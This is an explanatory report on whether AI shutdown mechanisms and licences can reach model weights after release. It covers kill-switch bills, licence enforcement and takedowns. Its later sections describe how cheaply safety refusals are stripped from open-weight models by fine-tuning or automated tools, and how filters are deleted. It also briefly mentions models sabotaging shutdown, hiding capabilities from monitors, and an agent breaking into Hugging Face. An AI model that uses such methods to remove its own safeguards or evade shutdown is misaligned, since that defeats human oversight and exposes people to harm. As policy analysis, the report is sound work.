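# Can a shutdown mechanism stay non-removable once an AI model's weights leave the developer?

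## What would it take for a shutdown mechanism to be non-removable?

A shutdown mechanism for an AI model is meant to let someone other than the party running the model stop it. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can simply stop answering requests. Shutdown is harder once another party has a complete copy, because the mechanism then has to work on machines the developer does not control, possibly against the wishes of their owner.

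A language model is a large file of numbers called weights. RAND, an American research organisation that has studied how to protect weights from theft, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Training sets the weights slowly, as a program feeds the model an enormous quantity of text and makes small adjustments to billions of weights until the model's predictions improve. Running the model, called inference, doesn't change the weights. A short program converts the user's words into numbers, passes them through a long series of multiplications with the weights, reads off the next fragment of text, and repeats. None of these steps requires the developer's permission or an internet connection.

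Training a model also takes far more hardware than running it. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) to train, but only a few to run. The same paper puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Smaller models need even less. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it could run on a single Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and that the smaller gpt-oss-20b could fit on a laptop.

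Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small amount of new data. It takes much less compute than the original training because the weights already hold nearly everything the model has learned. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write discharge letters in its own style, and somebody else might fine-tune the same model until it stops refusing certain requests. Both use the same procedure, so it is hard to release weights that allow the first use but prevent the second.

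### How weights leave the developer

The most visible way for weights to leave a developer is public release. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights. A developer can also install a model on a customer's machines. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running OpenAI's o3 model. Operators keep classified networks separate from the public internet, so a shutdown mechanism that depends on the model contacting its developer would be a poor fit there.

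The remaining route is theft or leakage. Meta vetted the people who asked for its early Llama model and made them sign restrictive terms, yet a copy soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) recount this in *Self-Destructing Models* and conclude that safety planning should assume weights will eventually become generally accessible.

A developer's leverage over someone who holds a usable copy of the weights depends on who that holder is. Customers are bound by a contract and can be located, unlike anonymous downloaders, and thieves have already shown that they will ignore legal prohibitions. Barnett argues that even with a small, known group of holders, authorities might be able to stop further spread but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy. Ordinary training already leaves copies on many chips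 and in saved checkpoints, and Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

### Where a control can sit

A shutdown mechanism stops a model from running. A usage control limits what a running model will do, or for whom. For example, a model may be trained to refuse requests for help with a weapon. A model can have robust refusals without a shutdown mechanism, or the reverse, though public discussion often conflates the two kinds of control. Either kind can be located in any of five places.

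| Place | Example of a shutdown mechanism | Example of a usage control |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding software | A start-up check with the developer's server | A filter on what goes in or comes out |
| Weights | A trained condition under which the model gives no useful output | A trained refusal, or knowledge left out of training |
| Chip | A processor that stops when its licence expires | A processor that runs only approved models |
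| Compute supply | A cloud company closing a customer's account | A cloud company restricting what customers may run |
| Law | An order to stop running or delete a model | A licence that forbids certain uses |

Some chip-level schemes rely on remote attestation, in which hardware uses a signed statement to prove to a distant party what it is and what software it runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that control through cloud companies does not reach machines that a holder keeps on its own premises.

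Surrounding software is the weakest of these places. A filter, for example, is a separate program that checks the user's request before it reaches the model, or the model's answer before it reaches the user, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. The weights produce the answer whether or not a filter checks it, so a holder who writes or edits the program that runs the model can leave the filter out. The image generator Stable Diffusion shipped with a filter that replaced offensive pictures with a blank image, and Henderson and colleagues observed that such a filter can be removed by deleting a few lines of code. A start-up check with the developer's server has the same weakness, because it is also an instruction in a program that the holder controls.

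According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, anyone can trivially disable filters, but they still help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. They also give companies that want to build a safe product ready-made parts to use.

Most "kill switches" in current news are controls on hosted systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes an OpenAI procedure in which an automated monitor alerts staff to a dangerous-looking agent, who must pause the agent's activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This may well work on OpenAI's own machines, but it has no counterpart on a machine where whoever holds the weights chooses which monitors to run.

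### Non-removable at what price?

If "non-removable" meant that no holder could ever remove the control by any means, no control inside the weights would qualify. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a holder can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and practical defences can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. Non-removability is therefore a matter of degree, measured by how much effort removal takes.

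The removal cost of a control is the cost of the cheapest way to get an equally capable model without it. Tampering with the copy in hand is one way, but the holder can also train a replacement on the model's outputs, switch to a different model that is just as good, or train a new one from nothing. The holder will take whichever is cheapest:

removal cost = min(tampering, imitation, substitution, training from scratch)

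Dividing the result by the cost of training from scratch gives a ratio between 0 and 1. A ratio near 0 means the control offers almost no protection. At 1, the control is as strong as any control on one model can be, because a holder gains nothing by starting from the controlled copy. Henderson and colleagues set this goal for their method. They want fine-tuning for a harmful task to cost so much that an adversary "would rather start from scratch".

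Casper and colleagues note that even where a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, the attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars in computing. If the model cost, say, $10 million to train, a $50 attack would put the ratio of removal cost to training cost at 0.000005. A holder of the weights also needs skill and suitable data, and data can be expensive. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained without certain hazardous knowledge, cites a figure of over $200,000 for making one collection of datasets and tests about such knowledge. Spending that much would raise the ratio about 4,000-fold, to 0.02. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether data is really such an obstacle. Once someone posted the data online, it would no longer be an obstacle for anyone else.

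An attacker may be able to get around a defence inside the weights by training a replacement model on the original's outputs. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), which trains image generators to resist tampering, excludes this attack from its tests on the ground that no defence in the weights can withstand it in principle. That argument concerns usage controls. A working shutdown switch would also stop the model's outputs, but a holder could collect them while the model still ran. The replacement would not count as equally capable if it were a poor copy.

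Henderson and colleagues point out that malicious actors can switch to an equally capable model if one is available without the control. They then only need to download that model, however well the first developer built the control.

Even a ratio of 1 gives only temporary protection, because the cost of training from scratch keeps falling. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If cost followed computing, the $10 million model would take about $370,000 to reproduce after three years at the slow end of that range, and under $170,000 after a single year at the fast end. How long a perfect control remains effective therefore depends on the whole field's progress.

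### Most users, and the holder with money

Making a shutdown mechanism difficult to remove deters only those who lack the means or motivation to remove it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users of open-weight models lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes adversaries by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, finance and time. Calling a control "tamper-resistant" means little without specifying which kind of adversary it should resist.

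*Deep Ignorance* argues that an adversary who can perform 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the computing, code and expertise to perform more. If so, the main barrier is the ability to fine-tune at all, and raising the number of steps needed to remove a shutdown mechanism from 100 to 1,000 would deter few of the people who could manage the first 100.

Making a shutdown mechanism hard to remove gives less protection in a public release, because one capable holder can remove it and share the modified model. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Someone with no technical skill can look for one of these instead of making one. A control on a public release therefore has to withstand the most capable holder who is willing to publish, which is far harder than withstanding the typical user. By contrast, the control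 on a model installed at one customer's site needs to deter only that customer and anyone who steals the model from them.

### What a hosted model allows and a released one does not

The developer of a hosted model can update its filters, monitor its use, revoke access or shut it down. Zhang lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them once the weights are released. Two OpenAI releases from 2025, an update to a hosted model and a set of open weights, show the difference.

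On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the worst effects, then on Monday began returning everyone to the previous version, a rollback that took around 24 hours. Users didn't have to do anything, because they were sending text to OpenAI's servers and OpenAI chose which weights processed it.

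In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the released models to bypass refusals, and that OpenAI could neither add mitigations nor "revoke access". OpenAI therefore tested the worst case before release by fine-tuning the larger model for harmful biological and cyber tasks. It concluded that even then the model stayed below the company's internal threshold for "High" capability. Casper and colleagues compare this release with the GPT-4o episode to argue that open release is irreversible. OpenAI could revert GPT-4o, but there is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies of gpt-oss-120b they already have. By their count, people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public library of models.

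In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to shut off access to two models it hosted. Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. At 5:21pm Eastern Time on 12 June, the company received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described that model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The programmer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. In the log in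 *13th June 2026* (Willison, 2026), an error message replaces the replies at 9:59pm, less than five hours after Anthropic received the directive.

Fable 5 also came back. A report by Amazon researchers of a way around its safeguards had triggered the controls, though Anthropic considered the bypass minor. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique over 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that global access to Fable 5 was restored the next day. The classifier runs in the software around the model, so someone who held the weights could have left it out.

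The episode is good evidence that a provider can stop a hosted model quickly when ordered to, and reverse the decision later. It is weaker evidence that stopping one model removes a capability from the world, because Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter, found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) promotes the AI Kill Switch Act partly by citing the June order. The bill would require frontier companies to keep the technical ability to throttle or shut off their most powerful systems. Companies already have that ability for the models they host. The developer of an open-weight model can still halt downloads, which the UK AI Security Institute expects to slow the model's spread, but the copies already on other people's machines keep working.

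## Can licences, takedowns or shutdown orders reach copies already downloaded?

Copies of a model on other people's machines keep working after the developer stops offering it, but the owners of those machines are still subject to the law. A developer can attach licence conditions to the weights or demand that websites take copies down, and a government can order a company to stop running a model. These measures rely on a person or company to act and do not change the file itself, so they work only if somebody can find whoever has the copy and that person or company has a reason to obey.

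### Licences that reserve a remote off-switch

A model licence sets out what people may do with the model's weights. Conventional open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, allow any use. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) add a list of forbidden uses, and the OpenRAIL versions let anyone copy, modify and share the model as long as they include the list. Some of these licences also contain a clause that looks like an off-switch.

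Stable Diffusion, an image generator that the Munich research group CompVis helped build, uses CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* licence (2022). The licence allows the licensor to "restrict (remotely or otherwise)" any use that breaks its terms. The same clause lets the licensor update the model electronically or modify its output, and requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. BigCode, a research collaboration on code-writing models, used a shorter clause in its own OpenRAIL licence that left out the updates but kept "remotely or otherwise".

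The phrase also appears in Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the earlier models in its open-weight Gemma family. In the version last modified on 1 April 2026, Google reserves the right to restrict any use it "reasonably believes" to be in violation. This is broader than the OpenRAIL wording, which requires an actual violation.

These clauses give the licensor a legal claim but no technical means of shutting the model down. The holder could delete any code that checked for a message from the licensor, just as they could delete a start-up check. The clauses do permit the licensor to block a violator if it finds a way to do so, and the violator could then hardly complain that the licensor had broken the agreement. This permission may be useful to Google where it hosts Gemma itself, because it can close an account, but Google has no means of using it on somebody else's laptop.

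RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* leaves enforcement to the discretion of whoever adopts the licence, and mentions the remote-restriction clause as one option. RAIL Initiative expects the restrictions to deter some misuse even if nobody enforces them, since a licensor always could, but warns that their mere presence might not be enough for openly released models. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (July 2026) similarly finds that such licences help to express expectations about responsible use but cannot govern downstream harm on their own.

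If a user breaks Google's terms for Gemma, Google may terminate the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy of Gemma and every model derived from it. This is about as close to a shutdown mechanism as a licence can come, but it still relies on the user to delete the copies. The CreativeML licence contains no such duty, and its copyright grant is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", though subject to the licence's conditions.

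Google announced in *Gemma 4* (2026) that its newest models would come under Apache 2.0, which, unlike the older Gemma terms, has no list of forbidden uses and no clause about remote restriction. Google had last changed the older terms the day before, and they still apply to the earlier models. According to the announcement, developers had by then downloaded Gemma models over 400 million times and made more than 100,000 variants.

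Only a minority of models have licences that restrict how they are used. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face and found that only about 650,000 had a licence. Of those, 12.1% used a licence with behavioural restrictions and 61.5% used a conventional open-source one. The restrictions therefore covered roughly 79,000 models, fewer than one in twenty of the total, though these included popular families such as Llama.

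### Has anyone enforced a model licence?

By late 2024, no developer had gone to court to enforce a model's licence. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) found that model makers had suspended some accounts, but that none had sought damages or an injunction. Developers of open image generators had good test cases, because their licences almost universally forbid uses such as making sexual images of people without their consent, and many people were making such images. None of the developers sued them. San Francisco's City Attorney did sue companies behind websites that misused open models, but the case used California's law against unfair business practices, so the city didn't need to rely on the licence.

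A foreign holder is even harder to pursue. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) take this as a sign that technical access to weights matters more than legal restrictions on them.

The legal basis for a lawsuit is also uncertain. A licence permits what would otherwise infringe the licensor's rights, and for ordinary software the relevant right is copyright in the source code. Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright covers weights, because a court could see them as a purely functional procedure for turning inputs into outputs. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also considers copyright unlikely, because it requires a human author, and notes that no court has settled the question.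 If copyright does not cover weights, someone who copies them and ignores the licence may not be infringing any right.

If a copyright claim failed, a developer might still have a claim in contract. BigCode's licence, for example, is worded as a contract as well as a licence of copyright and patent rights. However, a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Google's terms try to get round this by covering Gemma "regardless of the source that you obtained it from", treating use of the model as acceptance, and requiring anyone who passes on a copy to pass on the restrictions too. A court would still have to decide whether those terms bind a person who downloaded a copy after somebody had removed the notice.

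Henderson and Lemley raise a further difficulty, copyright pre-emption. Some US courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright law leaves free to copy. They don't think this is entirely bad, because broad private restrictions can discourage good-faith research and shut out competitors. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI to prohibit.

California's AI Transparency Act combines licensing with statutory duties. It requires providers of generative AI to put hidden markers in what their systems produce. If a provider learns that a licensee has changed the system so that it can no longer add the marker, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. Because the duty to stop comes from a statute, it may not depend on who owns the weights, but the provider still has to discover the change.

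The hard part of enforcing a licence is detecting violations. McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". Existing scanners can detect licensed code in a project, but they are less useful for detecting how someone uses it. The paper suggests that this gap may lead developers to build restrictions into their models by deliberately degrading performance in certain domains.

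Someone can break a licence without changing any of the model's weights. They may be deterred by the expected penalty, which is the probability of getting caught and losing in court multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a hospital that broke a licence had a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million. Its expected penalty would be $100,000, probably enough to make its lawyers insist on compliance. An anonymous downloader with a one-in-100,000 chance of the same loss would face an expected penalty of $10. These invented figures illustrate why a licence can control a known customer fairly well but have little effect on an anonymous one.

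### What happened when developers withdrew weights

The best-known attempt to get weights back involved Meta's LLaMA model. About a week after Meta announced it in February 2023, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that protects websites from copyright claims if they promptly remove material when a rights holder complains. In March, GitHub, a site for sharing code, took down a project that helped people download the weights.

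Meta's takedown notices could work on companies that had a legal address and something to lose. No single company could have removed LLaMA from BitTorrent, because its users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. Copies in a more convenient format were still on Hugging Face in 2025, two years after the leak. The notices also relied on a copyright in the weights that may not exist. GitHub could comply without deciding whether it existed, but someone who had a copy and fought the claim in court might have won.

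A Microsoft research team released the model WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and withdrew it within about a day, explaining that they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then other people had downloaded the weights and were uploading them again, which Microsoft's Apache 2.0 licence permitted. A year later, anyone could still download the largest version from Hugging Face, and hosting companies were still selling access to it.

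In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its public repositories on Hugging Face, including the one from which many programs automatically downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.5. Those programs broke for new users until their developers pointed them to a different address. Volunteers soon put up a mirror, and anyone who had already downloaded the file could keep using it.

All three models were popular, so these cases are a skewed sample. If a developer withdrew an obscure model within an hour of releasing it, the model might well disappear with few people noticing. But the models governments would most want to shut down are likely to be ones many people want to keep.

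Orders to delete a model are more likely to work when the authorities can name the holder. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, over its use of customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the resulting models. Unlike someone who downloads weights anonymously, Everalbum was a single company that had made the models itself and had to answer to the regulator afterwards.

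### What the AI Kill Switch Act would order

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, is the most direct attempt to put a shutdown duty into American law. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, on 23 July 2026. It would add a section to the law governing the Department of Homeland Security. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the rules cover, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*.

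Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to require each covered company to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

- stop inference of the model
- terminate users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the model down

The department would also have to consider graduated measures, in which a company might first slow the model down, disable one capability or switch customers to an earlier version. It would have to weigh the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

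An order to use these powers would require a "covered incident". The definition includes unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It also includes sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, a model hiding its capabilities or actions from a monitor, and a loss of control. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

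A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Penalties would reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a full year, for violating the emergency provisions.

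These requirements are demanding for a company that runs its own model, but the definition of a covered company leaves most copies of a downloadable model outside the rules. A company is covered only if the model's development used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices and the company meets three further tests: it operates the model or a system that incorporates it, it offers the model to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and it and its affiliates together earned at least $500 million from the model in the previous calendar year. Anyone who operates a model or makes it available only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

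| Where a copy runs | Would the company or person running it be covered? | What an order could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own hosted service | Yes, if it passes the cost and revenue tests | Stop the service |
| Another company's hosted service | Yes, if that company passes the same tests | Stop that company's service |
| A small commercial host | No, because its revenue is too low | Nothing |
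| A business's own machines, for internal use | No, because it doesn't offer the model to others | Nothing |
| A private person's computer | No | Nothing |

The definition in the second row applies to whoever operates a model, whether or not they developed it. A large American cloud company that earned $500 million a year from running a Chinese open-weight model could therefore come under the Act, even if the model's developer did not. An order against the company could remove a popular way of using the model while leaving the weights available to everyone else.

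Many open-weight models would probably fall below the bill's $100 million cost threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put the rental cost of the chips for the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, which might count under the bill's wording, but the total would have to be almost 18 times as high to reach the threshold. As algorithms improve, more capable models could also fall below it.

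The revenue test is based on what a company earned from a model in the previous calendar year. Read literally, it would exclude any model released this year, including Anthropic's Fable 5, which the June export-control directive took offline days after its release. The department might avoid this by treating successive versions as one technology or by changing the definition. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a similar gap. The sponsors cited a July 2026 incident, in which an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, as a reason for the bill. But that breach began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers incidents outside testing and models that a company offers to others.

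The bill does give the department a way to cover open-weight models. The department would have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology each year and consider, among other factors, "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". The bill doesn't specify how this factor should affect the definitions, so officials could decide that open release makes a model more dangerous and extend the duties to its developer, or that a shutdown duty makes no sense for released weights and exempt the developer.

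If the department did extend the duties, it would have to decide what "shut down such technology" means for a model with copies elsewhere, because the bill doesn't specify. If it means every copy in the world, no developer that had released weights could comply, so the rule would effectively ban covered companies from releasing them. If it means only the copies the company operates, a developer could comply by switching off its own servers, and perhaps taking down its download page, while the other copies continued to run. Higher penalties wouldn't help, because a company can't delete files from strangers' computers even if it is fined $20 million a day.

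The bill also does not require anyone to delete weights. It would require a company under a shutdown order to preserve them, along with records of the model's operation, so that investigators could study what went wrong.

The bill is some way from becoming law. In late November 2026 it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, although Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends (Broadband Breakfast). His influence is growing, since House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November. The Senate looks less promising. In September Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was planning his own kill switch bill, but senators said none of the AI bills was moving (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September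 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### How California and the EU dealt with copies elsewhere

California's legislature confronted the problem of released weights two years earlier, in Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown". An early draft defined this to cover all copies of the model and all models derived from it. Open-source developers objected that they could not switch off a copy on somebody else's computer, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, narrowed the definition. The final version covered the model's training and the copies and derivatives that the developer controlled.

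This answered the question that the AI Kill Switch Act leaves open. A developer could have released weights without breaking the shutdown rule, because the copies would have left its control. Before release, the bill would also have required developers to protect weights against theft and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. These duties would have mattered more than the shutdown rule for open-weight models, because they applied while the developer could still decide whether to release the weights.

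Even after the definition was narrowed, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they feared somebody might switch it off. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which requires leading developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents but includes no shutdown requirement.

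Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, terms taken from product safety. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power also covers open-weight models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the danger posed by the most capable models.

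A provider can withdraw a model, which stops further supply, by taking down its download page and asking other sites to do the same. Recall concerns copies that people already have. For AI systems (the finished products built on models), the Act defines it as any measure that aims to get the system returned, taken out of service or disabled, so a measure can count as a recall even if it fails. A carmaker can trace owners through registration records and offer them a free repair, so many owners bring their cars in. A developer of downloadable weights often has no list of users and nothing to offer them. It could publish a warning and ask people to delete the file, but it couldn't check whether they did. Özcan and colleagues conclude that released models "cannot be recalled", and note that the code of practice accompanying the Act encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on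 safeguards before release.

The AI Act can still reach some holders whom the American bill would miss. National authorities may order the operator of an AI system that presents a risk to correct it or take it off the market, and "operator" includes a business that uses the system. If a German company openly ran a recalled model in its customer service, the authorities could find the company and stop it. The Act's duties for users don't apply to a private person who runs a model at home for non-professional purposes, and a criminal would ignore them.

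### Do duties on the developer still help?

The case supporters make for the AI Kill Switch Act is mostly about hosted models. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says that developers of powerful models are not currently required to maintain a working ability to intervene. In the same announcement, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, says no law guarantees that these companies can shut a system down when it causes serious harm or slips out of human control. They are right that companies now choose whether to keep this ability. The bill's requirement would also reach the most capable models, because developers mostly keep those on their own servers, where a shutdown order can stop them.

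Another argument for imposing duties before release is that the law can influence a developer's decision to release weights but cannot undo it. Özcan and colleagues therefore propose tiered release, in which a developer would open a model's weights only after credible evidence that the risks are manageable. If an evaluation went badly, the developer could keep the model on its own servers, where a shutdown order would still work. This would restrict researchers and businesses that want to run or modify models themselves, including many with no harmful purpose.

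Critics reply that stopping one company's model does little to limit access to the capability. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* made this argument in June 2026, after the export-control directive against Anthropic's models, saying that an export control works only on something that exists in one place. Around the week of the ban, two Chinese developers released models that the article considered comparable, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, both with downloadable weights. The article also cited a UK AI Security Institute test in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated multi-step cyber-attack in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, and the article conceded that nobody had shown parity between Mythos and its rivals. It also accepted that an export control can gain some time.

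Other critics worry more about the power itself. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. For released weights, the most pressing question is what the switch would turn off. If officials announced that they had shut down a model while thousands of copies kept running, the public might well think the danger had passed.

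Whether pre-release duties would work better depends on how many countries impose them. A US rule could stop American developers from releasing weights, but users could still download Chinese models. In July 2026, Uren reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models, while Washington was preparing measures against some Chinese technology companies. If both governments went ahead, fewer new models would be released with open weights, but copies already downloaded would remain on users' computers, with only the safeguards their developers had trained into them.

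## How quickly have safeguards been stripped from released models?

The main safeguard in a downloaded model is its trained refusals. After training a model on its main body of text, the developer trains it further to decline certain requests, often using people's ratings of its answers. This changes how the model responds to a question about, say, making a poison, but leaves most of its knowledge of chemistry in place. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues found a small internal part of a model that could determine whether it refused a request. Without that part, models became much more likely to answer. Someone who wants to remove the refusals may therefore need to change very little of the model.

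### From $200 to a few minutes

Meta invested heavily in safety training before it released Llama 2-Chat, a family of open-weight chat models, in 2023. That October, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) that they had undone this training with one GPU and a budget of less than $200. The largest version, with 70 billion weights, then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests. It performed about as well as before on two tests of general ability, so someone with the weights would lose little by removing the safeguard.

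*Badllama 3* (2024), published nine months later, repeated the exercise on Meta's next generation of models. It reports that stripping the safeguards from the version with 8 billion weights took five minutes on one rented GPU and cost less than $0.50. The 70-billion version took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. Newer methods cut these times to one minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger. On a free cloud service, the smaller model took half an hour. The paper estimates that the GPU time needed to remove a model's safety training fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024, because of better algorithms.

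These studies still required someone who knew how to alter a model, but by 2026 free software had automated the work. Financial Times journalists report in *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026) that they used one such program to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about a lethal poison that the original had refused to discuss.

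The highest recent cost is for GLM-5.3, a model with 320 billion weights that the Chinese developer Z.ai launched in August 2026. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's tests of the model, puts the cost of removing its safeguards at about $1,200. This is almost 500 times the figure for Llama 3 70B, though GLM-5.3 has less than five times as many weights. The comparison doesn't show that refusals have become harder to remove, because different teams did the work two years apart and larger models need more expensive hardware. If GLM-5.3 cost, say, $10 million to train, the ratio of removal cost to training cost would still be only 0.00012.

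A holder may not need to spend that much. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, and keeps its own models closed, so it has an interest in this result.

A model's size offers some protection. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists exploiting the internet, notes that trying to remove refusals from the largest models may not work and can make them perform worse. However, researchers have demonstrated targeted removal of refusals on a model with a trillion weights.

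### How soon after release?

The developer of the program that the Financial Times used said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, the shortest delay reported. He was describing the success of his own software, but the claim is plausible given how little time the journalists needed. Even a developer that withdrew a model within a day, as Microsoft did with WizardLM-2, could now find altered copies already circulating.

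Other cases took days or weeks. Engenious, a company that advises on using AI agents, writes on its blog that Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August 2026 and that another team had stripped its refusals two days later. According to the same post, someone usually publishes an altered version of a strong open-weight model within a week. Gizmodo reported that a startup launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards the month after the model's release. The startup advertised this version for offensive hacking but said the model would still refuse to write about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

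By November 2026, Stokel-Walker could find altered versions of GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 and a recent DeepSeek model on Hugging Face. Several makers advertised their versions for cyber-attacks, and one claimed that its version of GLM-5.3 refused just 7.5% of harmful requests. Such claims are a weak guide to quality, since anyone can upload a file and call it unrestricted. The dates show how soon someone published an altered version, but not how soon anyone published one that worked as well as the original.

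### How many altered models are there?

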